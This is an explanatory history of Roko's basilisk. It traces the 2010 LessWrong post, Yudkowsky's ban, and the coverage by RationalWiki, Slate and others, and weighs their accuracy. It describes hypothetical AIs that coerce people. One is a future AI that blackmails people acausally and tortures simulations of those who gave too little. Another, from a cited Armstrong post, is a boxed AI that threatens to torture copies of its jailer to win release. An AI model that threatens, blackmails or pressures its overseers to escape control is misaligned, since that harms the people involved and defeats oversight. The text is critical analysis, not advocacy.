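# How Roko's basilisk spread: RationalWiki, Slate and later media coverage

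## The 2010 post and the ban on discussing it

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial intelligence (AI) might punish people who knew it could exist but did not do enough to create it. The user Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of it until October 2015. During the ban, the argument reached far more people than had seen the post. It spread first through RationalWiki, a volunteer-edited wiki that criticises pseudoscience and fringe ideas, often mockingly, then through a 2014 article in the online magazine Slate, and later through other journalism and encyclopedia entries. Much of this coverage portrayed LessWrong's members as believing and fearing the argument.

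Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and many of its early discussions were about his ideas on AI and on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. His research institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to make sure that the first superintelligent machine would be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's term for a machine that preserves what humans value. SIAI took donations, and Roko's post is about donors.

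Most of what an outsider can now learn about the episode comes from two wikis with opposite interests. LessWrong's own wiki page went up when the ban ended, and the forum had a reputation to repair. RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, openly mocks the forum. The two pages agree on the wording of Roko's central passage and of Yudkowsky's reply, but they leave out different details.

### The ideas Roko drew on

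Roko combined two of Yudkowsky's proposals. One, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. This was meant to give a machine goals without locking in today's moral opinions. Yudkowsky later called CEV obsolete as of 2004, but according to RationalWiki people were still discussing it as a current plan in 2010.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of every accurate copy or prediction of its reasoning. LessWrong's page illustrates this with a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, if both defect they get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $15 while the other player gets nothing. If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or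 $1 each, and TDT recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory, the more standard view, treats the copy's move as independent of yours and recommends defecting, which leaves you both with $1.

Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no contact between the two parties. Suppose Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows that he will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. She seems to have a reason to pay. If Bob reasons causally, the threat is empty, because by the time he exists her decision is in the past and punishing her gains him nothing. If he reasons as timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends, he might punish her anyway, since her accurate prediction of him works like a copy of his own reasoning. Nobody has formally shown that an agent following TDT would give in to threats of this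 kind.

### What Roko wrote

On 22 July 2010 Roko posted a jargon-heavy piece about the strain on people who think SIAI's work matters more than anything else. He asked how they could give all they had without feeling guilty about the people close to them. According to RationalWiki, some donors had partners who threatened to leave over the money. The next day Roko followed it with "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which presented the basilisk as one more burden on the altruist.

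Roko's argument assumes that humanity succeeds in building a benevolent superintelligent AI that acts on CEV. More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could have saved many of them, so by its own values it ought to have existed sooner. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish people who gave too little, they will give more and it will arrive earlier. So the AI, Roko wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to humanity's survival) and who gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to carrying out a threat, even when doing so no longer brings any benefit.

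By then the donors might be long dead, so the AI would punish simulations of them. In RationalWiki's account, it would simulate a person to predict their behaviour, then punish the simulation for that behaviour to influence the original person. This is frightening only to someone who thinks an accurate copy of you *is* you, as Yudkowsky and many LessWrong members did. LessWrong's page doesn't mention the simulations, and without them it is hard to see how the AI could punish anyone who died before it existed.

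In Roko's scenario, the AI would punish only a small group: people who were already trying to help, and perhaps only the less generous half of them. People who had never thought about existential risk would wake up to a world of plenty. Giving more out of fear would not make a donor safe, because Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to target people who had worked through the argument. They were better able to model the AI and so to feel the threat.

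Both wikis describe the threat imprecisely in their opening lines. In LessWrong's summary, the AI tortures anyone who imagined it and did not work to build it, but the passage quoted from Roko is about donors and punishment. The first paragraph of RationalWiki's article extends the punishment to everyone who failed to help, "including those who merely knew" that such an AI was possible. Further down, the article correctly limits the punishment to people who knew how important the task was.

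Roko called the punishment unjust, in a way he considered typically utilitarian, and raised it as an objection to CEV.

Roko also proposed a way to escape the punishment, which was to buy a lottery ticket after firmly committing to donate all the winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky regards as obviously correct, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. Some version of the buyer would therefore win and donate the money, and by Roko's reasoning this would spare the buyer, even though in nearly every branch the ticket loses and the researchers get nothing. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure". RationalWiki's article describes the remedy, but LessWrong's page omits it.

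### How readers and Yudkowsky responded

According to LessWrong's page, commenters broadly rejected the argument. Their main objection was that an AI that already exists has no reason to follow through on punishing people for past decisions, since doing so uses up resources and cannot make it exist any earlier. RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI.

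RationalWiki's main account of the thread is more dramatic. It says commenters complained that merely reading Roko's words had made their own punishment more likely, because they found the reasoning so compelling. Yet a later section of the same article, meant to calm worried readers, calls the deletion unfortunate because the comments contained "extensive refutation". The two descriptions are compatible, but the admission about refutation deserves more weight because it undercuts the article's more dramatic account and matches what LessWrong's side reports. The fear was real, though. After the deletion, some members who had read the post told others that it really was dangerous and that they should not look for it. Neither wiki says how many people read the post in 2010, so the proportion who were frightened is unknown. In a 2016 community survey cited by RationalWiki, 79.4% of respondents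 said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, but the respondents were self-selected and were answering six years later.

Yudkowsky replied by quoting Roko, announcing an exception to the usual way of talking, and writing "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". Yudkowsky then wrote in capitals that people should not think in detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail them, because only that kind of thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to go through with it. Yudkowsky argued that the sensible policy was to accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail, but conceded that nobody could yet prove this formally. The ban was meant to spare people nightmares, which Roko had said one person at SIAI was already having, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish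 enough to try such thinking knew enough detail for the threat to work, and was "not sure" of knowing enough either.

People understandably drew opposite conclusions from Yudkowsky's reply. Shouting about "a genuinely dangerous thought" made him sound like a believer, but he also said to ignore blackmail and doubted that any human could meet the conditions for it, which made him sound like a careful sceptic. In 2014 he said that Roko's version had always seemed wrong to him and that he had been worried about some unknown variant. RationalWiki's quotation of the reply stops before the qualification, although RationalWiki mentions elsewhere that Yudkowsky thinks it unfeasible for a human to model a superintelligence.

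According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours and left a notice in their place. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this alone would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". The word "hopefully" suggests that he had not completely ruled the idea out. He added that any further comments on the topic would also be deleted. LessWrong's page reproduces the angry reply in full but omits this notice, in which the site's founder said at the time that the post had hurt people.

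For some months, people called the argument "the Forbidden Post". "Basilisk" comes from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which vandals paint walls with an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Langford took the name from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. RationalWiki traces the comparison to a comment by the user jimrandomh under the original post, and the phrase "Roko's basilisk" to another user, cousin_it, in early 2011. The phrase caught on in Google searches only in late 2012, well into the ban.

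### What the ban did

Roko left the forum and deleted all of his own posts and comments, so that part of the record was lost too. He took the danger seriously himself. When he returned briefly some months later, he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", and put the probability of the harm he feared at around 1 in 500.

Moderators deleted comments about Roko's post without telling the people who wrote them. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong thread from December 2010, one member described being puzzled that nobody had answered a comment that touched on the post. The comment had been deleted. Its author had asked in it for a chance to edit it if it crossed a line, but had heard nothing. Another member found it "kinda creepy" that people did not know when moderators had censored them. That same week, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*,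 waitingforgodel announced a website that would track deletions from LessWrong in real time and let readers see the censored material. The same user had threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a post disappeared, by lobbying for a harmful law. Other members voted the announcement down heavily, and Yudkowsky did not give in.

Attempts to suppress something often draw more attention to it, a pattern called the Streisand effect. According to LessWrong's page, the ban had "the opposite of its intended effect", and RationalWiki's editors call the affair a spectacular failure of community management. The ban probably did backfire, since LessWrong and its harshest critics agree on this even though it embarrasses the forum.

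The ban did harm beyond the publicity it drew, because moderators deleted the rebuttals along with the argument. According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were generally full of counterarguments, so people worried by the basilisk had far fewer places to read why it fails. The forum's members knew the objections best, but they could not explain them there.

The ban also made it hard for members to speak for themselves. People still alluded to the topic and sometimes discussed press coverage of it, and about two and a half years in, Yudkowsky opened an "uncensored" thread on Reddit. But none of this produced a plain statement of what Roko had argued and what LessWrong thought of it. In *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 LessWrong thread, the user maxikov complained that an official position buried in comments, behind long chains of references, would never look as convincing as a well-formatted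 article, even a misleading one. Another member wrote that trying to hush up the post had been a mistake and that it should have been "a teaching moment".

Copies of the post survived outside LessWrong. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), a scholarly article by the anthropologist Beth Singler, cites a copy on RationalWiki. Outsiders could also find a furious reply in capitals, a notice about psychological damage, and pages in which line after line read "comment deleted". Without the missing comments, they could reasonably conclude that the forum believed in the basilisk. But as LessWrong's page points out, the outside sources that made this claim had no evidence for it except the moderation.

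LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its wiki page on the subject. By then, RationalWiki had been the main source on the affair for years.

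## How RationalWiki became the main public account

RationalWiki, which a few sceptics started in 2007, was interested in LessWrong before the basilisk appeared. Its page on LessWrong dates from 4 May 2010, eleven weeks before Roko's post, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which cites the revision history.

RationalWiki mixed its criticism of LessWrong with praise. In the March 2021 version of its page *LessWrong*, the editors call the forum's best writing "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful" and praise members for giving to charity and for changing their minds when they hear a good argument. They also complain about jargon, insularity and contempt for mainstream philosophy, and conclude that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good". The basilisk has its own section, which introduces it as the most prominent criticism of the forum.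 The section also reports that when Roko briefly came back, he wrote that he agreed the post "should not appear in public", which complicates a simple story of censorship.

### The emails and the separate article

RationalWiki's page on LessWrong kept mentioning the basilisk while the forum's moderators were deleting discussion of it. In the LessWrong thread *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013*, one member remarked that RationalWiki had been the only place to learn about the basilisk for at least two years, which would put its first mention there in early 2011 or before. RationalWiki's editors write in *Roko's basilisk* that they created a separate article after distressed LessWrong readers started emailing them because the forum refused to discuss the idea.

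Nobody has said how many emails there were, but the same LessWrong thread makes the story believable. One member, who did not know who to turn to, asked whether the site could help with mental health problems set off by "the forbidden Roko post". Another reported hearing from several traumatised people and blamed almost all of the trauma on Yudkowsky's behaviour. These people took the basilisk seriously largely because he had reacted so drastically.

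RationalWiki may have caused some of this distress itself. Members asked whether the people writing to its editors had found the idea there, if it was the only place to read about the basilisk. A defender of the article replied that this was like telling atheists not to criticise the God of the Old Testament because it upsets believers: "Sunlight disinfects." The comparison is weak because believers already know about God, while some of RationalWiki's readers were learning about the basilisk for the first time. A better defence is that the idea was already public and frightened people needed somewhere to find the rebuttals.

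The separate article existed by 23 February 2013, when a blogger copied part of it, and was probably quite new. David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor who also posted on LessWrong, wrote in the open thread that it had been "totally not ready" when the comics writer Warren Ellis and then the novelist Charlie Stross linked to it. He had spent the past few days "desperately fixing it up", and thought it was still terrible. Someone was evidently rewriting the article that week, because two surviving copies differ. In the copy of 23 February, the idea of an AI punishing people who fail to help it is "conventionally comprehensible". A personal blog post of 25 February, also called *Roko's basilisk*, has nearly the same passage and cites no source, but there the idea is "simple enough" and what follows is "the weird bit".

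RationalWiki's editors say that searches for "Roko's basilisk" took off in late 2012. If the separate article appeared only in early 2013, it cannot have started the rise. RationalWiki's older page about LessWrong might have helped, as might press coverage. In July 2012, Nitasha Tiku wrote about New York's futurists for the news site Betabeat, and RationalWiki's editors cite her article as an example of journalists using the basilisk to fill space.

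The links from Ellis and Stross brought the article a much larger audience. Gwern, a LessWrong member with a popular website, guessed that Stross's blog post alone would reach 100,000 people over the following year. This was a rough extrapolation from Gwern's traffic of about 4,000 visitors a day. Within days, the economics blog Marginal Revolution had also linked to the subject. When a member asked whether RationalWiki was promoting the story, Gerard answered that it "didn't push this at all" and that he had no idea why Ellis had picked it up.

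### What the article contained

RationalWiki's editors linked to a saved copy of the deleted post and to screenshots of Yudkowsky's reply, his deletion notice and threads that moderators had stripped. They also looked for the idea's origins. In February and March 2010, Stuart Armstrong had published two LessWrong posts, one about a boxed AI that threatens to torture copies of its jailer and one introducing acausal blackmail. By July, according to RationalWiki, people at SIAI were already discussing something like the basilisk. So Roko was probably not the first to think of it, although people came to blame him for it.

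Most of the rest of the article explains the ideas that the argument depends on, such as the view that a copy of you is you. The tone is often mocking. Readers learn that much of it will make more sense if they read "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". In February 2013 Gerard said that the hardest part of writing the article was describing the affair accurately without normal, intelligent readers reducing it to "serve the AI God or go to Hell". By 2021 the text included a warning against that reading, although the suggested religious substitutions encouraged it.

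Some of the explanation became more accurate. In the February 2013 text, the AI may punish anyone who fails to help it, and more severely punish those who knew how important the task was. By March 2021 the editors had added that, "technically", only people who knew this and did too little to help were at risk, which is much closer to what Roko wrote.

The article ends its discussion of the argument with a section called "So you're worrying about the Basilisk", which Gerard described in 2013 as a distillation of things that had helped people. It begins by listing the conditions the threat depends on. A human must be able to model a superintelligence, this particular AI must come to exist, and it must be able to reconstruct a close copy of you from surviving evidence. Torturing the copy must also be the best use of the AI's resources, and the copy's pain must count as yours. Each added condition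 makes the threat less probable, even though the extra detail makes the story more gripping.

The editors then explain why ignoring the threat should defeat it by leaving the AI no reason to carry it out. If the AI can simulate you accurately, it will see that you ignore blackmail, so threatening you gains it nothing. If it can't, it can't tell how you would respond, and whatever it tortures is not a good enough copy to be you. The editors credit the policy of ignoring blackmail to Yudkowsky's angry reply. They also borrow an objection from Stross. If the AI develops by improving itself over many generations, people alive now have only a remote influence on it, and blaming them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother.

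Much of the remaining advice is practical. Decision theories don't bind anyone, so a person who gets terrible results from one can drop it. Anxious readers should spend time with people outside LessWrong, talk about other things, and consider seeing a therapist, who will know how to treat a fear the patient already knows is unreasonable.

This is sensible and kind, and was hard to find elsewhere during the ban. But an article written for frightened people should not have made them first read a long stretch of jokes mocking people who share their fears, and a line near the top saying that merely "reading this article" exposes them to the hypothetical punishment.

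LessWrong members had a different complaint. In the 2013 thread, one objected that the article treated them as if they thought the basilisk feasible or important, when members discussed hypothetical cases all the time without being seriously worried. This member singled out a line saying that LessWrong did not believe in the basilisk, just in almost all of the premises that add up to it, and pointed out that only a fairly small share of members even ranked unfriendly AI as the biggest existential risk. A milder version of the line was still in the article in 2021, and it still attributed the premises to LessWrong as a whole.

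According to LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, sites like RationalWiki spread the assumption that the ban existed because users accepted the argument. But RationalWiki's editors wrote only that "some people", mainly on LessWrong, took the idea seriously, and they said that neither the forum nor Yudkowsky advocated it. Still, they gave far more space to the frightened members than to the unconvinced ones, so a casual reader could easily miss the disclaimer.

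### David Gerard's part

Gerard joined RationalWiki about a year after it started. He began posting on LessWrong in October 2010, three months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, and went on to write more than 3,000 comments there. In *RationalWiki's take on LW*, LordSnow (2012) asked LessWrong members what they thought of RationalWiki's page about them. Another user replied that Gerard and Tetronian, both regulars on LessWrong, had helped write it.

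The discussion was fairly hostile. A member, Vladimir_M, argued that RationalWiki's writers assumed mainstream academics and the centre-left were right about everything, and treated serious dissenters as crackpots or extremists. He thought this approach worked well enough for physics but badly wherever respectable institutions were themselves biased. Gerard denied that the site was "heavily ideological" and asked for examples from its better articles, admitting that plenty of the others were very bad. He called it "really a skeptics' wiki" and told members that its writers did love LessWrong and should be thought of as an "unpleasable fanbase".

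A long, hostile essay from 2024 portrays Gerard as having soured on LessWrong during 2013, become obsessed with the basilisk, and set out to make it the centre of the forum's public image. Its author admits to strong opinions and to not being a disinterested observer. Its evidence includes hundreds of edits to the RationalWiki article from early 2013 onwards, and an early remark by Gerard that the affair would be "in every history of the site forever".

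The edits show that Gerard gave the article a great deal of attention over many years and had a large influence on it, but they don't show why. An editor with a grudge might revise this article hundreds of times, but so might one who was correcting mistakes, answering complaints or adding to its long list of television references. Judging motive from the edits would require knowing what each of them changed. The remark about every history of the site could be an ambition or a good prediction.

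Gerard's comments from February 2013 fit poorly with the claim that he wanted to embarrass LessWrong. When two well-known writers linked to the article, he wished they hadn't. He also planned to add that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk feasible or important, to calm worried readers. But he was writing to LessWrong members and had reason to sound conciliatory, and his feelings may have hardened later. He may well have wanted both to help frightened readers and to make fun of the forum that had frightened them, since the article does both.

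### Which way Roko's argument ran

The most serious dispute about accuracy concerns what Roko wanted people to do. An earlier version of RationalWiki's article opened by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because so much is at stake if he exists. The article called the basilisk "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about superintelligence, or even to donate money. In October 2015, the LessWrong member who announced the forum's new wiki page objected that nobody had ever given an example of anyone using it this way. The member wrote that Roko had argued the opposite, that nobody should build the AI because it would torture people.

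On this view, RationalWiki's editors had confused a conditional statement with an argument that uses it. The conditional was that if people build an AI that acts on CEV, it will punish donors who gave too little. This doesn't recommend anything by itself. Someone who accepts it and believes that such an AI will be built can conclude that the punishment will happen, and decide to pay up, which helps to build the AI. Someone who accepts it but believes that the punishment must never happen will conclude that people should build a different kind of AI instead.

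Roko's comments support the second reading. RationalWiki's own article quotes him as wanting to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people who work or donate to reduce existential risk). When another commenter said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to SIAI's gates rather than more donations, Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

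Roko's post also considers the first response, so it is too simple to say that he argued the opposite. He wrote that donors could "give even more" to avoid punishment, though he doubted that this would make them safe. His lottery scheme is also a way of paying. If Roko had only wanted to discredit CEV, he would not have needed an escape plan. He seems to have wanted SIAI to change the design and to have offered donors a cheap way to comply in the meantime.

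RationalWiki's old opening was still misleading. Roko's post discusses how donors might respond to a threat, not how to raise money with one, and there is no sign that SIAI ever used the threat that way. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to use it for fundraising. In the 2013 thread, one LessWrong member suggested that Yudkowsky might not mind the idea spreading "in a deniable way". Another thought it more likely that he wanted to keep it off the forum because readers would assume that members believed it. The second explanation fits his behaviour much better.

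By March 2021 the editors had improved the wording. The article said that the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager and "suggests" that people should accept certain ideas or support them financially, which no longer implied that somebody was using the argument on other people. But the introduction still presented the basilisk only as an argument for giving money, and Roko's objection to CEV came much further down.

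The same LessWrong member suspected that RationalWiki's mistake had spread by citogenesis, the process by which an unsupported claim gains apparent support because later sources copy earlier ones. The member's two examples were an article on the website Outer Places, which said Roko claimed that everyone should work to "appease an omnipotent AI", and an August 2014 Business Insider article, which concluded that readers had "better help the robots". Both articles present the argument as a reason to help the AI, but neither quoted sentence borrows RationalWiki's wording. Business Insider's article also came out a few weeks after Slate's, so its writer could just as easily have got the idea there. Readers can also reach this interpretation unaided, since it is the obvious way to simplify a story about a punishing AI. RationalWiki may have been the source in both cases, but the quoted sentences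 are not enough to show it.

### The article's readers before Slate

RationalWiki's article remained the main public account for years. In November 2014 a LessWrong user noted in *Todays xkcd* that it was "pretty solidly on top of google search". Another, V_V, thought RationalWiki might have misrepresented the basilisk but that Yudkowsky was in no position to complain, since his ban had left people with nowhere better to read about it. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger who was unsure how seriously LessWrong had ever taken the idea still recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject". A member told a newcomer in a later LessWrong thread, *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama*, that RationalWiki's article had "made the whole thing popular".

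On 15 June 2014, a month before Slate's article, a member of MetaFilter, a site where people share and discuss links, shared *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Most of the text is copied almost word for word from RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, and the first half of the title matches a phrase on RationalWiki's page about LessWrong. According to the post, some people who know LessWrong's ideas "have suffered serious psychological distress", and some members try to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI cannot copy and torture them.

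The MetaFilter member also shortened the passage, putting an ellipsis after the words about distress. In RationalWiki's 2021 text, the passage continues "even when they're fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". If that clause was already there in 2014, the cut made people who were anxious about something they didn't really believe seem to believe it.

Many MetaFilter users reacted accordingly. Within minutes, one wrote that LessWrong's members "religiously worship" Yudkowsky, his Harry Potter fan fiction and all-powerful AIs, and 61 people marked the comment as a favourite. Another had always assumed LessWrong was a low-key forum about cognitive biases and "could not have imagined this". Several users came up with objections, including that a future AI might just as well punish people who *did* help create it. They were apparently unaware that Yudkowsky had made a similar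 point in the original discussion. One of them thought LessWrong's members sounded like "nuts" if they were changing their lives over this. Only a few urged caution. One pointed out that LessWrong said it didn't advocate the basilisk, and another that the thread was judging a community by its worst episode.

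## What Slate told its readers in 2014 and how accurate it was

On 17 July 2014 the online magazine Slate published *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* by David Auerbach, a technology columnist there. He began with a mock warning that reading the article "may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment". He compared the basilisk to internet horror legends such as Slender Man and to the videotape in the film *The Ring*. In his description, an "evil, godlike" AI tortures anyone who thinks about it too hard, and resurrects the dead to torture them again.

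The comparison describes how the story spread well. LessWrong's own wiki page likens the basilisk to shock sites and to creepypasta, horror stories that people copy around the internet, because people enjoy sending each other links that will supposedly harm them. But the comparison gets Roko's argument wrong, since his AI would punish donors who gave too little. Auerbach says near the end that the basilisk "poses you no threat" unless you accept the theories behind it, but only after spending most of the article on the scarier version.

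### The evil AI and its wealthy believers

Auerbach describes LessWrong as a meeting place for analytical people who want to improve their thinking and their lives. He says that rich technologists such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil have promoted and funded Yudkowsky's institute. He writes that what follows may sound crazy, but that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it".

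He never says what "it" covers. He says that Kurzweil takes 150 vitamins a day in the hope of living until the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people. He also says that Thiel and Yudkowsky are enthusiastic about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. None of this concerns the basilisk. A reader could easily conclude that Silicon Valley investors were afraid of the basilisk, but the article contains no evidence that any of them had an opinion about it.

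Auerbach then describes Roko's idea as a "somewhat malevolent AI" that punishes people who don't do its bidding, but Roko's AI was benevolent. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* explicitly distinguishes it from villains like HAL and Skynet, and calls it the one "we get if everything goes right". The difference matters because an evil AI might obviously torture people, whereas Roko worried that an AI built to SIAI's own plan might do so to save lives. Towards the end of the article, Auerbach doubts that Yudkowsky's circle will create "either Roko's Basilisk or Eliezer's Big Friendly God", as if these were two different machines, though they are the same one in Roko's post.

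### Newcomb's problem and the basilisk's boxes

Auerbach uses Newcomb's problem to explain why anyone would fear a machine that doesn't exist yet. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

An alien shows you two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and Box B contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only Box B. A week ago the alien's supercomputer, which has always been right, predicted your choice. The alien put $1 million in Box B if the prediction was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that you would take both.

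The argument for taking both boxes is that the alien has already filled them, so whatever is in Box B, you will be $1,000 richer if you also take Box A. The argument for taking only Box B is that people who do so leave with $1 million, while people who take both leave with $1,000. The paradox doesn't require an infallible computer, or even a good one, although The Conversation says it depends on whether you believe the computer is infallible. Suppose the computer predicts correctly with probability *p*, whatever you choose. Taking only Box B then pays $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and taking both pays $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). Box B alone pays more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. People who take both boxes reject this calculation because it uses your choice as evidence of what is in Box B, even though your choice can't change the contents.

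Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you should take only Box B, because the computer's prediction depends on the same reasoning as your choice. Auerbach adds a case adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the alien opens Box B and shows you that it is empty. Auerbach says that under TDT you should still take only Box B and go home with nothing. His simplest explanation is that the computer has to simulate you to predict you, so you might be the simulation. If you are, turning down the $1,000 makes the computer predict that the real you will take only Box B, and the real you gets $1 million.

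Auerbach then gives his version of the basilisk, in which you may be in a simulation that it is running. It offers you two boxes of its own and tells you that if you take only Box B, the box will contain eternal torment, because it wants you to take both. In that case, Auerbach writes, you had better devote your life to helping create the basilisk.

This vivid scenario differs from Roko's argument. RationalWiki notes that Roko did not use the idea that you might be the simulation, which came from Stuart Armstrong's post about a boxed AI. Roko's AI punishes a copy of you, whereas in Auerbach's version you may already be the copy, which is alarming even if you don't care what happens to copies. Auerbach replaced a premise that most of his readers would have rejected with one that is much harder to dismiss.

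Auerbach's use of the boxes is also confusing. TDT recommends taking one box, but in his version giving in to the basilisk means taking both, which he calls "the two-box deal". LessWrong's page marks that phrase with a "sic", presumably because TDT advises against taking two boxes. Auerbach's basilisk has also "told you" its terms, while acausal blackmail is supposed to work without any contact.

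A bigger problem is that Newcomb's problem contains no threat. The alien doesn't care which boxes you take, whereas a blackmailer wants you to comply and has no reason to threaten someone who reliably refuses. TDT's advice about the boxes therefore doesn't settle whether you should give in to blackmail. Auerbach writes that if the basilisk sees that blackmail gets you to help, it will blackmail you "as a rational actor". He never considers what it would do if you refused, the case RationalWiki's editors rely on when they tell worried readers to ignore the threat.

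Auerbach also calls TDT an "article of faith" on LessWrong and says it has "very definite advice" about Newcomb's problem. TDT did give definite advice there, but the theory was unfinished. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it put off the formal statement of how an agent should decide.

### What Auerbach said about LessWrong's members

Auerbach says that Yudkowsky "reacted with horror" and quotes his angry 2010 reply. The quotation skips from the text in capitals about blackmail to the complaint about "a genuinely dangerous thought". It omits the lines where Yudkowsky says to ignore all blackmail and doubts that anyone knows enough for the threat to work. Those lines would have given Slate's readers the main objection to the basilisk, made by the man who had supposedly panicked about it. Auerbach then adds a sentence about nightmares and breakdowns that goes beyond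 the surviving record.

Auerbach is more careful about the reason for the ban. He writes that Yudkowsky censors the topic because he thinks the idea itself is dangerous, not because he thinks the basilisk "exists or will exist". This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's 2010 reply. Anyone who remembers the article as saying that Yudkowsky expected the basilisk to punish him is mistaken, since the article denies this.

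Auerbach also claims that "at least some" LessWrong members believe everything the threat depends on. This is probably true, since Roko had taken the danger seriously and others had been distressed. But the article doesn't say how many members believed it, and the only frightened person it quotes is Roko. Auerbach says Roko blamed LessWrong for leading him to the idea. In the longer passage that RationalWiki's editors quote, Roko goes back further and regrets the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

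Auerbach adds that believing in the basilisk may simply be a "referendum on autism", a line he credits to a friend. The LessWrong member who announced the forum's wiki page in October 2015 took this to mean that a significant number of members accepted Roko's reasoning, and that they did so because they were autistic. The member objected that Auerbach hadn't addressed how many members believed it, if any did. This is a good objection, because Auerbach suggests that autism explains the belief without showing that there was a group of believers. Crediting the line to a friend doesn't make him less responsible for printing it.

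The same member worried that articles like Slate's make Newcomb's problem look like the hobby of an odd website, even though professional philosophers disagree about it. This criticism is less fair to Auerbach, who tells readers that the problem has "baffled no end of decision theorists".

At the end of the article, Auerbach writes that he worries less about the basilisk than about people who believe they have "transcended conventional morality". His example is Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky answered that with enough people the specks are worse, because tiny harms add up. Auerbach thinks this kind of reasoning, together with messianic ambitions and a lot of money, will end badly. He finishes by begging "Almighty Eliezer" not to torture him for writing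 the column.

Many people share Auerbach's dislike of the dust-speck answer. Roko shared his objection to this kind of thinking, and called the basilisk's punishment unjust and typically utilitarian. Auerbach missed this because he had made the AI malevolent, and he treated Roko's argument as an example of the thinking Roko was criticising. According to LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky denied that such an AI would be friendly or utilitarian, because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. Auerbach also suggests that Yudkowsky and his colleagues think themselves infallible, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's admission in a reply that he couldn't yet prove his main point.

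### Yudkowsky's explanation on Reddit

Yudkowsky explained himself at length on Reddit in 2014. In the passages that LessWrong's page quotes, he says that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He was shocked that somebody who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly put it on the public internet. He regretted not making it absolutely clear at the time that his yelling didn't mean he thought Roko was right.

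By his own account, Yudkowsky dismissed Roko's scenario immediately, because it was obvious to him that an AI acting on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would never torture people for failing to help create it. He instead considered the whole family of similar ideas, and thought some unknown variant might get round the objections. He believed that hearing about such an idea could hurt people and could not benefit them, so he saw no reason to leave Roko's post up, however implausible the idea was.

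Yudkowsky also explained more fully why the basilisk fails. He conceded that the commenters' main objection in 2010, that the AI gains nothing by punishing people once it exists, isn't decisive. Theories like his, on which agents can cooperate without causally influencing each other, also cast doubt on that objection. He put more weight on the possibility that the AI is bluffing. The best outcome for the AI is that you believe the threat and comply, and it never carries the threat out. For the threat to work, you would have to know the AI well enough to be sure it wasn't bluffing, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, had that knowledge. Two AIs that understood each other very well and both wanted to cooperate might reach that certainty, but a person has no reason to work that hard to make a blackmailer's threat credible.

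This answer is much better than his 2010 one, although he wrote it with "some reluctance" and said he was withholding other objections in case this one had a flaw. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong member called the reply "really good actually" and suggested reposting it on the forum with less sarcasm.

Critics still have reason to doubt parts of Yudkowsky's account. In 2010 he wrote that Roko "just did something that potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do evil things. That seems to refer to the post itself, and his reply never mentioned unknown variants. His claim that it never occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that the post might be correct dates from four years later, when the affair had become embarrassing. But the 2010 sentence goes on to urge people to be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE", and people do take precautions against dangers they think unlikely. Most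 likely he thought in 2010 that the argument failed but was not sure, and by 2014 he remembered being more certain than he had been.

### How many people the basilisk frightened

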